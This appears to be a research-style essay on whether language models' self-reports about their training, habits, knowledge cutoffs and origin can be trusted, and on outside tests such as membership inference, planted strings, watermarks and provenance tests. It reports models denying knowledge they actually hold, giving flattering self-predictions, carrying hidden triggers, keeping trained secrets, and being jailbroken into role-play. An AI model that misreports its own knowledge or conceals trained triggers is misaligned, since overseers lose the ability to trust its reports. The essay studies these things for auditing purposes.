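A test of the service itself has to include the kind of request that might be relayed. If DeepSeek relayed only selected users of programming tools, as Anthropic says, a journalist who typed "Who are you?" into its website would not have tested the relayed traffic. A test can also miss relaying that is rare. If a company relayed 1% of its requests at random, 100 test questions would miss it 37% of the time. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, is too large for most people to run themselves. Even at half a byte per parameter, the weights alone would fill 1.4 terabytes of memory. Most testers would have to rent the model from another host, which could add its own instructions.

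A customer and Anthropic could check whether Kimi was relaying requests to Claude, and they would not need to ask the model about its identity. The customer would send Kimi several ordinary-looking requests, each with an agreed label followed by ten random digits, and keep the digits secret. Anthropic would search its records for the label and report the digits it found. Anthropic would have a 1 in 10 billion chance of guessing any one set, so a correct report would show that the request had reached Claude, even if Anthropic stood to gain from saying so.

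## Models' descriptions of their own learned behaviour

Outsiders usually can't look up what a developer rewarded in post-training, so a model's claim that "I was trained to flatter users" may be the only evidence they have. The claim contains no specific detail, such as a secret number, that a customer and the company could compare. Its value as evidence depends on how the model came to produce it.

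When a model describes its own behaviour, it may be repeating a written account of how it should behave that it learned in training, as Claude learned the document that Weiss extracted. Repeating the account requires no insight into its own behaviour. A model may also have picked up a habit from examples and be able to describe it, even though no text did. Otherwise it is confabulating, usually from what people write about chatbots. Any of these could produce the sentence "I was trained to be cautious", and the sentence could be true each time.

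### When a report has the right cause

Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, count a self-report as introspection only if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism that helped cause the report. They apply this criterion, which is close to Šekrst's second condition for testimony, to two conversations with Google's Gemini models.

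In one example discussed by Comșa and Shanahan, Gemini wrote a short poem about elephants and then described its creative process in six steps, from brainstorming to revision. It claimed to have read the poem aloud several times, which it cannot do. The other steps are what a human poet might report, and Comșa and Shanahan conclude that the model was imitating such reports.

Comșa and Shanahan asked Gemini to estimate its temperature, the setting that controls how random its choice of words is. At a low setting, the model cited its consistent, unsurprising answers and correctly guessed "low". They accept this as a minimal case of introspection, because the setting affected the text and the text affected the guess. At a high setting, however, the model answered that it had no temperature setting.

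*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) describes an objection by Song and colleagues, who argue for a stricter test in which introspection requires privileged access, meaning access that outsiders lack. Anyone who read Gemini's answers could have guessed its temperature in the same way. The objection matters in practice whichever definition is better, because if a model's only evidence about itself is its own output, an investigator can examine that output directly and doesn't need the model's account of it.

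People also give convincing explanations of their judgements without observing what caused them. In 1977 the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often cannot observe the mental processes behind their judgements, and instead explain their choices using general beliefs about how people decide. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) discusses this argument alongside a 2005 experiment by Johansson and colleagues. Participants picked the more attractive of two faces, and the experimenters sometimes secretly swapped the chosen face for the rejected one before asking for reasons. Many participants did not notice the swap and explained a choice they had not made.

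Such explanations can also be right by luck. A shopper who says she chose a coat for its warmth may be correct, but a stranger could have guessed the same reason, because people often choose coats for warmth.

Smith and Miller pointed out in 1978 that Nisbett and Wilson's evidence compared individuals' reports with effects measured across groups, so it could not show what any one person had access to. Later work also suggests that people do not invent everything they report. In a version of the face experiment that used a brain-computer interface, participants' reports reflected both their real decisions and the misleading feedback, and the feedback had more influence when the internal evidence was weak. If models behave similarly, a questioner's suggestions will influence their answers most on the subjects about which they have stored the least information.

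### Models that predict their own answers

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) tested for privileged access by having Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o each predict Llama's behaviour. They recorded Llama's responses to thousands of prompts, such as a list of countries to continue. They then fine-tuned both models to answer the same questions about those responses, such as what the second letter would be.

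On new tasks, Llama predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's behaviour correctly 31.8% of the time. When the two models swapped roles, GPT-4o predicted itself correctly 49.4% of the time and Llama predicted GPT-4o correctly 36.6% of the time. Each model predicted itself better than the other model did, so general ability cannot explain both results. Extra training examples did not close the gap, and GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama levelled off at 35.2%.

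The researchers then changed GPT-4o's behaviour by fine-tuning it on 1,000 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers, with no questions about GPT-4o itself in the training data. Where its behaviour had changed, GPT-4o's predictions of its own behaviour matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time, so they partly followed the change.

Before fine-tuning, the models did little better at predicting features of their own responses than if they had always guessed the most common answer. Even after fine-tuning, they could not predict features of long responses, such as the name of the main character in a story. Binder and colleagues suggest that a model internally works out its answer and then identifies the requested feature, which would work only when the answer is short.

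If that is the mechanism, it does not help a model describe its training, because its weights contain no record of the process. The model might correctly predict that it would choose a risky investment but have no information about whether its developer trained it to do so.

### Habits that no text described

In *Tell Me About Yourself*, Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025) came closer to testing claims about training. They fine-tuned one version of GPT-4o to choose the riskier option in questions about money and other prizes, and another to choose the safer option. The training examples never mentioned risk or described the pattern. The researchers then asked each version to describe its attitude to risk in one word. The risk-seeking version answered "bold" 54% of the time, "aggressive" 23% and "reckless" 20%. The risk-averse version answered "cautious" every time.

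The comparison between the two versions is good evidence because they were trained on the same questions with opposite answers, so general knowledge about assistants cannot explain why they described themselves differently. Some test questions included the statement that the model had been fine-tuned to have a certain attitude, and the model had to say which one. A correct answer is evidence of which attitude the model was trained towards, but not that the training took place, because the question already included that information.

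The training apparently made the model more likely to talk about risk whoever the subject was, so part of the effect was not really self-description. When the researchers asked how risk-seeking "my friend Lucy" was, the risk-seeking version tended to call her risk-seeking too, though less strongly. Adding examples in which six other people made ordinary choices almost eliminated this, but the model still described itself as risk-seeking.

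In another experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4o to steer users into saying a particular word, which did not appear in the training dialogues. The model could then pick the word from a list of 100 with over 90% accuracy.

Models had more difficulty reporting hidden triggers. Betley and colleagues trained some models to aim for one word or another depending on a code in the user's message. Control models saw the same codes and words, but with no connection between them. The researchers asked both groups whether their behaviour depended in an unusual way on some feature of the user's message. The models with a trigger gave "yes" a probability of 0.95, compared with 0.75 for the controls.

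A "yes" has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.3, so it would raise a 20% suspicion of a trigger to 24%. A "no" would lower it to about 5%, so a denial was more informative in this test. None of the models could identify the trigger. The study also did not cover models trained to hide a trigger, the case that would matter most to an investigator.

### Looking for the cause inside the network

Lindsey (2026) notes in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* that conversation alone can't distinguish introspection from confabulation. In experiments that Anthropic first published in October 2025, Lindsey created a known internal cause for the model to report. While the model is running, the researcher adds the pattern of internal activity that represents a concept, such as oceans, and then asks whether the model notices an injected thought.

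Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 noticed the injection and named the concept in about 20% of trials under the best settings, according to *Introspection or entropy?*, a re-examination of the results. Macar, Yang and colleagues, in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, found no false alarms in similar tests. If that also holds for the Claude models, a correct report is strong evidence of an injected concept. The lack of a report is only weak evidence that no concept was injected, because the models missed about 80% of them.

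A model may also detect that something has changed without being able to tell what. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) found this in large open models, which often guessed a common, concrete word such as "apple". A model that says "I notice a thought about apples" can therefore be detecting a real change but making up its content. Similarly, a model that says "I have been trained to hide something, and it is my dislike of one company" could be right that it was trained to hide something but wrong about what, though nobody has tested that.

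Fine-tuning can improve this skill. *Training Introspective Behavior* (2025) describes a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model that learned to name injected concepts, including ones not in its training. But these experiments all concern what is happening in the network when the researcher asks, whereas a model's training usually took place months earlier.

Atkinson and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B to make choices for 100 fictitious characters, each of whom cared about five features of a product to different degrees. One character might want a quiet washing machine and not mind the price. The training data contained only choices. In separate conversations, the researchers asked the model how much weight it had given to each feature, and compared its answers with the weights they inferred from its choices.

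Early in training, the model's choices already matched the characters' preferences well, with a correlation of 0.82, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. Its descriptions of those choices were poor, with a correlation of 0.25. After more training on choices alone, the correlation rose to 0.92 for choices and 0.83 for descriptions. A model can therefore behave consistently for some time before it can describe what it is doing. When the researchers trained all the layers of five sizes of Qwen3, only the largest learned both to make the choices and to describe them.

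The researchers then looked for a sign of this change inside the network. They trained 32 pairs of adapters, with one adapter in each pair trained on top of the early version of the model and the other on the late version. For each adapter, they measured which parts contributed to the choices and which to the descriptions. The overlap between the two averaged 0.34 for the models that described themselves accurately and 0.08 for the others, where 1 means identical patterns of contribution.

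This is evidence that the accurate descriptions had some of the same causes as the choices, which is what Comșa and Shanahan's condition requires. Investigators cannot yet use the scores to test a single model. The scores varied so much that an accurate model one standard deviation below its group's average would score 0.08, the same as the average for inaccurate models. Atkinson and colleagues also point out that an accurate model with a low score might be confabulating and be right by chance.

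Even when a model's internal state causes its report, the report may describe the state after the question rather than before it. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) had eight open models rate states such as their happiness or interest from 0 to 9 during conversations. They compared the ratings with estimates from probes, which measure a state from a model's internal activity. Where the ratings and estimates were clearly related, the estimate from before the question explained only 2.0% of the variation in the ratings, compared with 13.6% for the estimate from just after it.

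Asking the model for a rating shifted the measured state by about three standard deviations, and so did asking about the length of its previous response. Artificially changing the state usually changed the rating too, so the ratings had an internal cause. But the question had already altered that state before the model answered. Jailbreaks are often much longer and more forceful than "how happy are you right now?", so they may well alter it more.

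### Self-knowledge or knowledge of AI in general

*Strangers to Themselves* provides the most thorough evidence against relying on models' self-descriptions. It tested nine models from six companies with nine evaluations on subjects such as demographic bias, giving in to pushback, lying under pressure and breaking rules while carrying out tasks. It ran three of the models (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro) both with and without reasoning, which produced twelve sets of results in total.

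Each evaluation contained many situations. In the pushback test, for example, each situation was an academic subject, and the researchers measured how often each model abandoned a correct answer in that subject. They then asked each model to predict its own rates and calculated the correlation between the predictions and the measurements. The correlation was high only if a model tended to predict higher rates for the situations in which it misbehaved more often.

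| What the model saw | Whom the question was about | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | Itself | +0.04 |
| A description of the situation | AI agents in general | +0.16 |
| Its own measured rates in other situations | Itself | +0.19 |
| The exact test questions | Itself | +0.24 |
| The exact test questions | AI agents in general | +0.28 |

With only a description to go on, the models' predictions about themselves were almost useless. Seeing the exact questions raised the correlation to +0.24, which on its own would look like modest self-knowledge. But the models did just as well when the researchers asked what "capable AI agents in general" would do. (The difference between +0.24 and +0.28 is within the margin of error.)

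This generic-subject control matters because a model can describe itself correctly using only general knowledge about assistants. Suppose a model generates the statement that it tends to give in when users dispute its answers about law, and tests show that it does. If most assistants do this, and the model would describe any of them the same way, its statement came from general knowledge. It would have described itself the same way even if it were an exception. The likelihood ratio for a claim that sets the model apart from others is therefore close to 1, however often its statements are correct.

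Other comparisons gave the same result. The models' predictions about themselves correlated almost as well with other models' behaviour (+0.25) as with their own (+0.27). The average of the other models' predictions about themselves forecast a model's behaviour better (+0.35) than the model's own prediction did. Given a model's measured history, Claude Sonnet 4 predicted the model's other results better than the model did from the same history (+0.28 against +0.19). The best predictor was the average measured behaviour of the other models, with a correlation of +0.53.

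The models often had something distinctive to know about themselves. On general capability, differences between models accounted for only about 4% of the reliably measurable variation, because the models found the same subjects hard. On rule-breaking during tasks, they accounted for up to 97%. Poor self-prediction is therefore stronger evidence that a model lacks self-knowledge on the rule-breaking tests, although those tasks were also longer and harder to predict.

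Asking models about themselves, rather than about AI agents in general, consistently made their answers more flattering. In the six evaluations where a high rate was bad, models that saw only a description estimated their own rate to be 15 percentage points lower than the rate for agents in general. The gap was 9 points when they saw the exact questions. A model's statement that it "would never do that" therefore offers little reassurance.

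In one evaluation, models gave a flat denial when asked about any named model, but gave more informative answers about AI agents in general. The denials hid general knowledge about AI, so they don't show that a jailbreak would release the truth about the model itself. A jailbreak that removed the denial might get the model to apply that general knowledge to itself, which would sound like a confession.

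The models in the study may have recognised the public tests and behaved unusually well on them. The leading models did not predict their own behaviour measurably better than the smaller ones did, but the margin of error allows for a small advantage. The researchers could not fully rule out that some models knew more than they reported.

### Why both sets of results can be right

Binder and colleagues, who found self-knowledge, asked models about one short response, which the network can partly compute while answering the question. *Strangers to Themselves* instead asked how often a model does something across many situations. According to the study, no single run of the network contains this rate, because it depends on how the weights respond to many different inputs. The two studies agree where they overlap. When Binder and colleagues trained Llama to predict whether it would change an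 answer after the question "Are you sure?", it was 74.5% accurate, compared with 76.5% for GPT-4o predicting Llama.

Fine-tuning explains another part of the difference. Binder and colleagues trained models on facts about those models. Betley and colleagues gave theirs one strong, uniform habit, and Atkinson and colleagues trained theirs on the same choices until accurate descriptions appeared. A commercial model acquires thousands of weaker tendencies, many of which it shares with competing models. In *Strangers to Themselves*, four models fine-tuned on records of their own behaviour learned to predict the kind of result they had trained on, but the training also changed their behaviour, so their predictions partly described how they had behaved before it.

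By comparing models with opposite habits, Betley and colleagues showed that training affected the models' self-descriptions. They did not test whether another model could have predicted the same behaviour. *Strangers to Themselves* did test this, but on habits whose origin nobody had controlled. An investigator with an ordinary commercial model has not controlled the origin of its habits either, and should expect its self-descriptions to be mostly generic unless the developer gave it a written account to repeat.

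### The date when training data ends

A model's knowledge cutoff, the date when its training data ends, is one of the few facts about training that outsiders can check. They can ask the model for the date and then test which events it can describe.

*LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) used 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025 that nobody could have predicted to find dates after which a model's answers suddenly became worse. Some models had two or more such drops, possibly because their developers had added newer text at a later stage. The table gives the date of the last drop.

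| Model | Developer's date | Model's own answer | Last measured drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024 version) | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (0528 version) | Not published | July 2024 | July 2024 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2023 | December 2023 | September 2023 |
| Claude 3 Opus | August 2023 | 2021 | August 2023 |
| Grok 4 | November 2024 | October or November 2023 | January 2025 |
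| gpt-oss-120b | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |

Of the 34 models with a measurable drop, more than half gave a cutoff date at least six months too early. Both of OpenAI's gpt-oss models and OpenChat 3.5 gave the same wrong date, September 2021, which was the cutoff for GPT-3.5. They may have learned it from text by or about that model, much as other models seem to have learned the name ChatGPT.

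Correct answers may come from text too. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, using 2,226 dated facts about the American economy, share prices and interest rates. Llama 3.3 70B again gave Meta's published cutoff of December 2023, but its accuracy on these facts fell to about the level of guessing after mid-2021. Its answer matched Meta's announcement but neither the cutoff measured from news nor the one measured from finance. Those two cutoffs are more than two years apart, so a measured cutoff depends on the subject as well as the model.

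Behaviour that fits a model's stated knowledge cutoff does not independently confirm that date. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) notes that GPT-4o gave its cutoff as October 2023 and denied knowing about anything later, but warns that a model's knowledge can extend a few months past the stated date. The same post-training could have taught GPT-4o both the date and the denials.

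Qian and colleagues also asked the models to choose a value for each fact and say whether they knew it or were guessing. The models' claims about knowing or guessing were more informative than their stated cutoffs. The table below divides the facts at the point where each model's measured knowledge ended, with percentages and ratios calculated from the published results.

| Model | Claimed to know earlier facts | Claimed to know later facts | Likelihood ratio |
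|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54% | about 0% | over 20 |
| GPT-4o | 40% | 3% | about 13 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 43% | 4% | about 11 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 78% | 22% | 3.5 |

A model's claim to know a fact is fairly good evidence that the fact falls within the period the model knows about. Comparing the date in the question with a learned cutoff cannot fully explain this, because among facts from the same period, GPT-5 was 18 percentage points more accurate on those it claimed to know.

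"I don't know" answers were much less reliable. GPT-5 correctly answered 61% of questions about facts it claimed not to know, when guessing would have got about 27%. For example, it denied knowing Intel's share price at the end of January 2021, then correctly "guessed" $55.51. If the same is true of other subjects, a model's denial that it has seen some information is weak evidence that the information was missing from its training data.

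A change in the prompt could also remove nearly all of the claims with little effect on the knowledge. Telling GPT-5 to answer as if the date were before the event reduced the share of answers in which it claimed to know the outcome from 39% to 1%, while its accuracy only fell from 76% to 75%.

### "Have you seen this dataset?"

Developers and auditors often need to know whether a model trained on the questions in a test, because such training makes its score much less informative. The simplest approach is to ask the model, but nobody appears to have published a proper measurement of how accurate a plain "yes" or "no" is. A "yes" may be wrong because many web pages discuss famous datasets, and a model can learn a dataset's name and contents from them without having trained on the dataset itself. If the model saw the questions without the dataset's name attached, it may answer "no" even though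 it trained on them.

Researchers have tested whether models recognise text from datasets that may have been in their training data. The *Data Contamination Quiz* (2023) shows a model an original question from a dataset among reworded versions and asks it to pick the original. The model's choice is behaviour to be analysed, rather than a claim about its training. To check the method, the researchers trained models on 1,000 examples from each dataset, then built quizzes in which all, half or none of the items came from those examples.

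*Polish Medical Visual Question Answering* (2026) used the quiz on medical exam questions and found negligible signs of contamination. The researchers advise caution about this result because the quiz's standard instructions name the dataset and the part of it that the question comes from, and the Polish questions were not an established dataset with a name that models would know.

Naming the dataset could also influence the model's answers, but the quiz limits this effect because the name does not reveal which version is the original. A more serious problem is that the original may read more naturally than a reworded copy. A control quiz on questions written after the model's training ended would show how often the model picks originals for their style alone.

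### What these experiments leave out

None of these experiments used a jailbreak. *Strangers to Themselves* varied the tone of its questions and the incentives it described, and found that no version generally improved self-knowledge. The instruction to GPT-5 to answer from an earlier date applied only mild pressure. The audits of planted objectives applied stronger pressure, but to models that researchers had trained to keep a secret, and most commercial models may have no such secret.

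It is unknown whether a jailbreak makes a model's description of its own habits more or less accurate. It might remove a bias toward flattering self-descriptions, but it might also give the model a role to play. Macar and colleagues found that models detected injected concepts best when answering as the trained assistant, which many jailbreaks tell them to stop doing. Betley and colleagues trained models to pursue one secret word as themselves and another when playing a character called Quanta-Lingua, and the models could describe both goals. An investigator who jailbreaks a model by giving it a character may therefore get an accurate description of how that character behaves rather than how the model usually behaves.

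Betley's risk experiment would be a good way to test whether jailbroken models can still describe their learned behaviour accurately. Researchers could apply the same jailbreak to the risk-seeking model, the risk-averse model and ordinary GPT-4o, and ask each what its developer had secretly trained it to do. If the first two still gave opposite answers, the jailbreak would have left that ability intact. If all three said they had been trained to seek risk, the jailbreak would have destroyed evidence that researchers could have obtained with a plain question.

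## Tests that do not rely on what the model says

Investigators can check many claims about training without asking the model about itself. They can measure the probability the model assigns to a text, compare its outputs with another model's, search the training data if the developer has published it, or obtain the developer's records. Leading questions cannot bias these results, though each method has its own errors.

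### Membership inference

Membership inference is a way to estimate whether a particular text was in a model's training data. The investigator feeds the text to the model and records the probability it gives each token. Training on a text raises those probabilities, so the investigator combines them into a score and counts the text as training data if the score is above a chosen threshold. The method requires token probabilities, which many commercial services do not provide. In principle, it can detect texts that the model would never reproduce.

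Some texts are easy for any model to predict, so better versions of the test compare the model's score with that of a reference model that was not trained on the text.

Early results were often too optimistic. Researchers took their training texts from before a model's cutoff date and their comparison texts from after it, so a test could succeed just by distinguishing old topics from new ones. On several such benchmarks, Das and colleagues beat the best reported methods with classifiers that did not use the model at all. When *OLMo-Detect* (2026) compared more closely matched texts, the best method had an AUC of only 0.68. The AUC is the chance that a random training text scores higher than a random text from outside the training data, so guessing gives 0.5.

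In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) ran a cleaner experiment by repeating the last 50 billion tokens of OLMo 2 1B's pretraining. They prepared 7,814 pairs of similar documents and added one document from each pair, chosen at random, to the training data. The developers' original model was trained on the same data in the same order, except for the added documents, so it was a nearly perfect reference. The table gives results for new documents that appeared once in training. The last column is calculated from the detection rates.

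| Reference model | AUC | Training documents detected, with 1% false positives | A prior of 20% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.52–0.57 | At most 1.6% | At most 29% |
| Same data in a different order | 0.745 | 3.7% | 48% |
| The original model | 0.767 | 3.8% | 49% |
| The original model, adjusting for noise in each document | 0.778 | 8.8% | 69% |

No outsider has a reference this good for a commercial model, and even with it the test missed over 90% of the documents.

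Repetition makes detection much easier. The test detected 6% of scientific papers the model had seen once, 41% of those it had seen four times and 79% of those it had seen eight times, though the last two figures come from only about 100 pairs each.

Training on a collection is also easier to detect than training on a single document. With the original model as the reference, 13 matched pairs were enough to detect it 80% of the time, at a 5% false positive rate. A newspaper with thousands of articles therefore has a better chance of detecting training than the author of one essay, provided it can find similar articles that the developer did not use.

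Those comparison articles matter because training on some documents also makes similar ones more probable. In this experiment, training on scientific papers raised the log probability of papers the model had never seen by almost twice as much as a paper's own inclusion added. Without matched papers, an investigator could mistake the model's familiarity with a type of writing for training on a particular text, and testing more papers would not remove the error.

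A developer can also weaken the test by paraphrasing its training data. In *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing*, Ertan, Böge and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on rewritten texts that kept the original meaning. Membership tests using the original wording then became much less accurate.

### Why the false positive rate is hard to prove

In *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue that these tests can never give convincing proof against a commercial model. Proof would require knowing the false positive rate, which is the probability that the same model, trained without the disputed text, would still score above the threshold. Measuring that rate would mean training such models, but outsiders don't know the rest of the training data or the exact procedure, and the training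 would be prohibitively expensive.

Researchers have tried using texts published after the cutoff date, but these differ from older texts in topic and style. Texts from just before and just after the cutoff are more alike, but the developer may have last collected data from the source of these texts a year earlier, in which case neither group was in the training data.

A publisher could instead compare an article with its own unpublished drafts. But drafts differ from the article in polish, and publication also changes what other people write. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J. K. Rowling had picked the name "Harry Potter" at random from a list that also included "Leo Osborne". A model trained on Wikipedia but not on the novels would still give the published version a higher probability than a version about Leo Osborne, because Wikipedia discusses Harry Potter.

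Banaei and colleagues could build the missing comparison only because OLMo 2's developers had published the training data, its order and the intermediate models. The objection still holds for closed models, so a high membership score is a reason to investigate further, but its likelihood ratio is unknown.

### Strings planted in advance

Before publishing its web pages, a publisher can create the missing comparison by generating 1,000 random strings, hiding one chosen at random in the pages' code, and keeping the other 999 private. Once a model comes out, an investigator ranks all 1,000 strings by the probability the model gives them.

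If the model never saw the planted string, it has no connection to the publisher's random choice, and any of the strings could equally well have been the planted one. For N strings, the chance that the planted one ranks in the top k is then:

P(rank ≤ k | model never saw the string) ≤ k/N

A planted string that ranks first among 1,000 candidates gives p = 0.001, and one that ranks tenth gives p = 0.01. The unused strings provide the baseline that would otherwise require training a second model without the planted string, which is too expensive. The test works however the model behaves, because the publisher chose which string to plant at random.

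The figure of 0.001 is P(S | not H), not the probability that the developer is innocent. If the planted string would rank first half the time when the developer did use the pages, the likelihood ratio is 500, which raises a prior of 20% to 99.2%. The publisher also has to report every attempt, because one that planted 50 strings and mentioned only the best result would have about a 5% chance of a first place by luck. If the publisher deposited the full list with a third party before publication, it could not choose the "planted" string afterwards.

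In *Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks*, Wei, Wang and Jia (2024) tested the idea on BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters whose training data already contained hashes, long computer-generated codes that look random. They compared the probabilities BLOOM assigned to these hashes with those it assigned to newly generated ones, and could reliably detect hashes that occurred more than about 90 times in the training data. One very long hash was detectable with only 12 occurrences.

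A publisher would need to put the same string on many pages, which gives the developer a chance to notice and remove it. The method also requires token probabilities, and it comes too late for text already online. A positive result shows that the model learned from pages containing the string, but those pages could include copies on other sites.

*Leave No TRACE* (2025) does not need token probabilities. Its method rewrites a dataset so that the word choices follow a secret statistical pattern, called a watermark, then checks for that pattern in a model's ordinary answers. It detected the watermark in every test, across four datasets and three families of models. The tests covered fine-tuning, where one dataset can influence a model far more than it would among trillions of pretraining tokens.

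### Tests for copied weights

A company can exploit a rival's model by starting from its weights or by training on its answers. Copied weights are easier to detect because fine-tuning usually preserves much of the original model's behaviour.

Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, give a suspect model and its possible parent the same short random texts and count how often they produce the same next token. They also compare the suspect with unrelated control models in this way. The test reports a relationship only if the suspect matches the parent significantly more often than it matches any control. On benchmarks of more than 600 open models, 90–95% of the relationships it reported were real, and it found 80–90% of the real ones.

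The choice of controls can cause false positives. Two medical models built independently may agree because they cover the same subject. If all the controls are general-purpose models, that agreement will look like evidence that one medical model was derived from the other.

A newer test identifies related models by their shared mistakes. Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026), in *Stemma*, selected 40 multiple-choice questions to which the original model consistently gives wrong answers that an unrelated model rarely gives. They then asked the suspect model these questions with the options in different orders. Across 770 pairs of models, the test detected 87.8% of the related pairs with a 1% false positive rate. At those rates, a positive result would raise a 20% prior probability that two models are related to about 96%.

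On the same pairs, four older methods, including the next-token test, detected at most 19.4%. Much of the difference came from the prompt format. When every model received plain text, the best older method detected 81.6%. An investigator should therefore check that a test's published error rate was measured under conditions like those of the disputed service.

*Stemma* needs token probabilities from the original model but only ordinary answers from the suspect model. A company that knew which questions to expect could train its model to answer them differently. Zhang, Safronov and Martin say that nobody should accuse a company based on this score alone.

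A developer that shuffled its training data at random and recorded the order can use that order like a planted string. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* tests whether a suspect model's behaviour correlates with the order. An unrelated model's behaviour should show no such correlation, because the shuffle was random.

### Tests for distillation

Training on a rival's answers leaves fainter traces. In *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026) collect answers from several possible teachers and measure how much more probability the suspect model assigns to each teacher's answers than an earlier version of the same model does. In tests on 19 small models that the researchers had distilled themselves, the true teacher almost always ranked first among four candidates.

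That result assumes that one of the candidates was the teacher. When the researchers also had to decide whether any candidate was the teacher, they detected 13 of the 19 cases. They then removed the true teacher from the list to see whether the test would wrongly identify another model. It made no such errors in 19 cases when they had set the threshold using other models distilled from the same teacher, but it made 5 when that teacher was new to the test. Even zero errors in 19 cases is compatible with a false positive rate of up to about 15%.

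The method also depended on the teachers' written reasoning. Its accuracy at identifying DeepSeek-R1 as the teacher fell from 100% to zero when it had only R1's final answers. Outsiders would have trouble using it for a commercial teacher whose developer hides the full reasoning, though the developer could use it.

A developer can make its model's answers easier to trace by watermarking them with a secret key. *Watermark Basins* (Chang, Elsahar and colleagues, 2026) compares a suspect model's answers with the teacher's answers under the real key and under 999 decoy keys. If the real key gives the closest match, p = 0.001, by the same calculation as for planted strings. At that threshold, the test detected 79% of distilled models with the easiest watermark setting and 45% with the hardest.

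With the hardest setting, the test did no better than chance when 10% or less of the training examples carried the watermark, but it detected over 90% of the models when 75% did (at a 1% false positive rate). Detection was also much weaker after further fine-tuning on ordinary text, or when the test covered a different subject from the distillation data. Models distilled on mathematics, for example, showed almost no sign of the watermark in chat. A company that mixed a rival's answers into a much larger dataset could well pass the test, so a negative result is weak evidence of innocence.

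According to Chang and colleagues, Claude models released from August 2026 onwards watermark their text. That is too late for the watermarks to help test Anthropic's allegations about Moonshot's use of Claude between May and July.

### Searching the training data

When a developer publishes its training data, an investigator can search it for a disputed text without access to the model. For a long, distinctive passage, the risk of a chance match is negligible. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) traces a model's outputs back to documents among trillions of training tokens.

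A search can also show which part of the data contained the text. *How Much Is Left Matters* (2026) searched the training data for OLMo 2 for problems from MATH-500, a mathematics test. Of the 219 problems long enough to check, 77 (35%) had a 25-word passage in the data. The general web text contained passages from only 7% of the problems, so most of the exposure came from specialised mathematics collections, which no output from the model could have established.

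Exact searches miss paraphrases, and a match does not prove that the document caused a particular answer. But these searches are useful for checking whether control texts were in the training data. Banaei and colleagues searched 8.3 tebibytes of training data for overlaps of at least 40 words and had to discard 156 documents they had expected to be new to the model.

When the training data is closed, investigators have to test the model itself, and later training can hide what it learned. Given the first 60% of a MATH-500 problem, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed the rest exactly in 54.6% of cases. Two DeepSeek models fine-tuned from Qwen's mathematics models did so in only 0.2–3.4% of cases, although the original models' training data was also part of theirs.

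### Logs, inventories and public summaries

Courts may not need any of these tests. Ertan and colleagues point out that in *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025), a US federal court relied entirely on documents and the company's admissions when it ruled on the use of books in training. A developer's data inventory can settle whether the developer used a text, if the inventory is complete and detailed enough. An entry that listed only "Books3" would not identify the books in that dataset. Outsiders usually need a court order, a regulator or the developer's cooperation to see such records.

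Access logs are evidence that someone obtained text, which they may or may not have trained on. A publisher's server logs may show that a developer's crawler downloaded an article, but the developer could have filtered it out before training. Similarly, Anthropic's logs of requests it attributes to Moonshot are evidence that somebody received Claude's answers, but not of what Moonshot did with them. Rawat and colleagues note that providers detect distillation mainly through such records, for example by linking accounts that share internet addresses. Nobody appears to have published a false positive rate for this method, and its main risk is attributing an account to the wrong company.

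The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. The rule covers models released in the EU after 2 August 2025, and developers of older models have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to PYMNTS's *EU Publishes Mandatory Template for Disclosing AI Training Data* (2025). The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) calls the required information a "common minimal baseline".

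Mondaq's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data* explains that the template has three main sections, which developers complete in prose. Developers that continue training a model after release must update the summary every six months, or sooner if there is a major change. A company that modifies someone else's model needs to describe only the data it used for the modification.

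These summaries can show that a developer used scraped web pages, licensed archives or its own users' data. They are not searchable lists of documents, so a publisher usually can't use one to check whether a particular article was included. An article's absence from a summary is therefore not evidence that the developer left it out of training. But if a developer has denied using a category of data, its summary may contradict that denial.

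### Matching the test to the claim

Statistical tests are most useful for claims about training texts and a model's origin. For a claim about learned behaviour, an investigator can test saved versions of the model from before and after each training stage, as researchers did to find when models became sycophantic. This can show which stage produced the behaviour, but only the developer's records can show whether anyone intended it. Claims about instructions and past actions concern a particular service, so the operator's records are usually the best evidence.

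| Claim | Best independent check | Access needed | What it may leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I learned from this text" | Corpus search, a planted string or a long exact match | Published data, token probabilities or the model's outputs, respectively | How the developer obtained the text |
| "These are my instructions" | Comparison with the operator's copy | A published prompt or the operator's cooperation | Why the operator wrote them |
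| "This company made me" or "that model taught me" | Provenance test for copied weights; watermark or access logs for distillation | Outputs from both models; the teacher's key or logs | Partial distillation |
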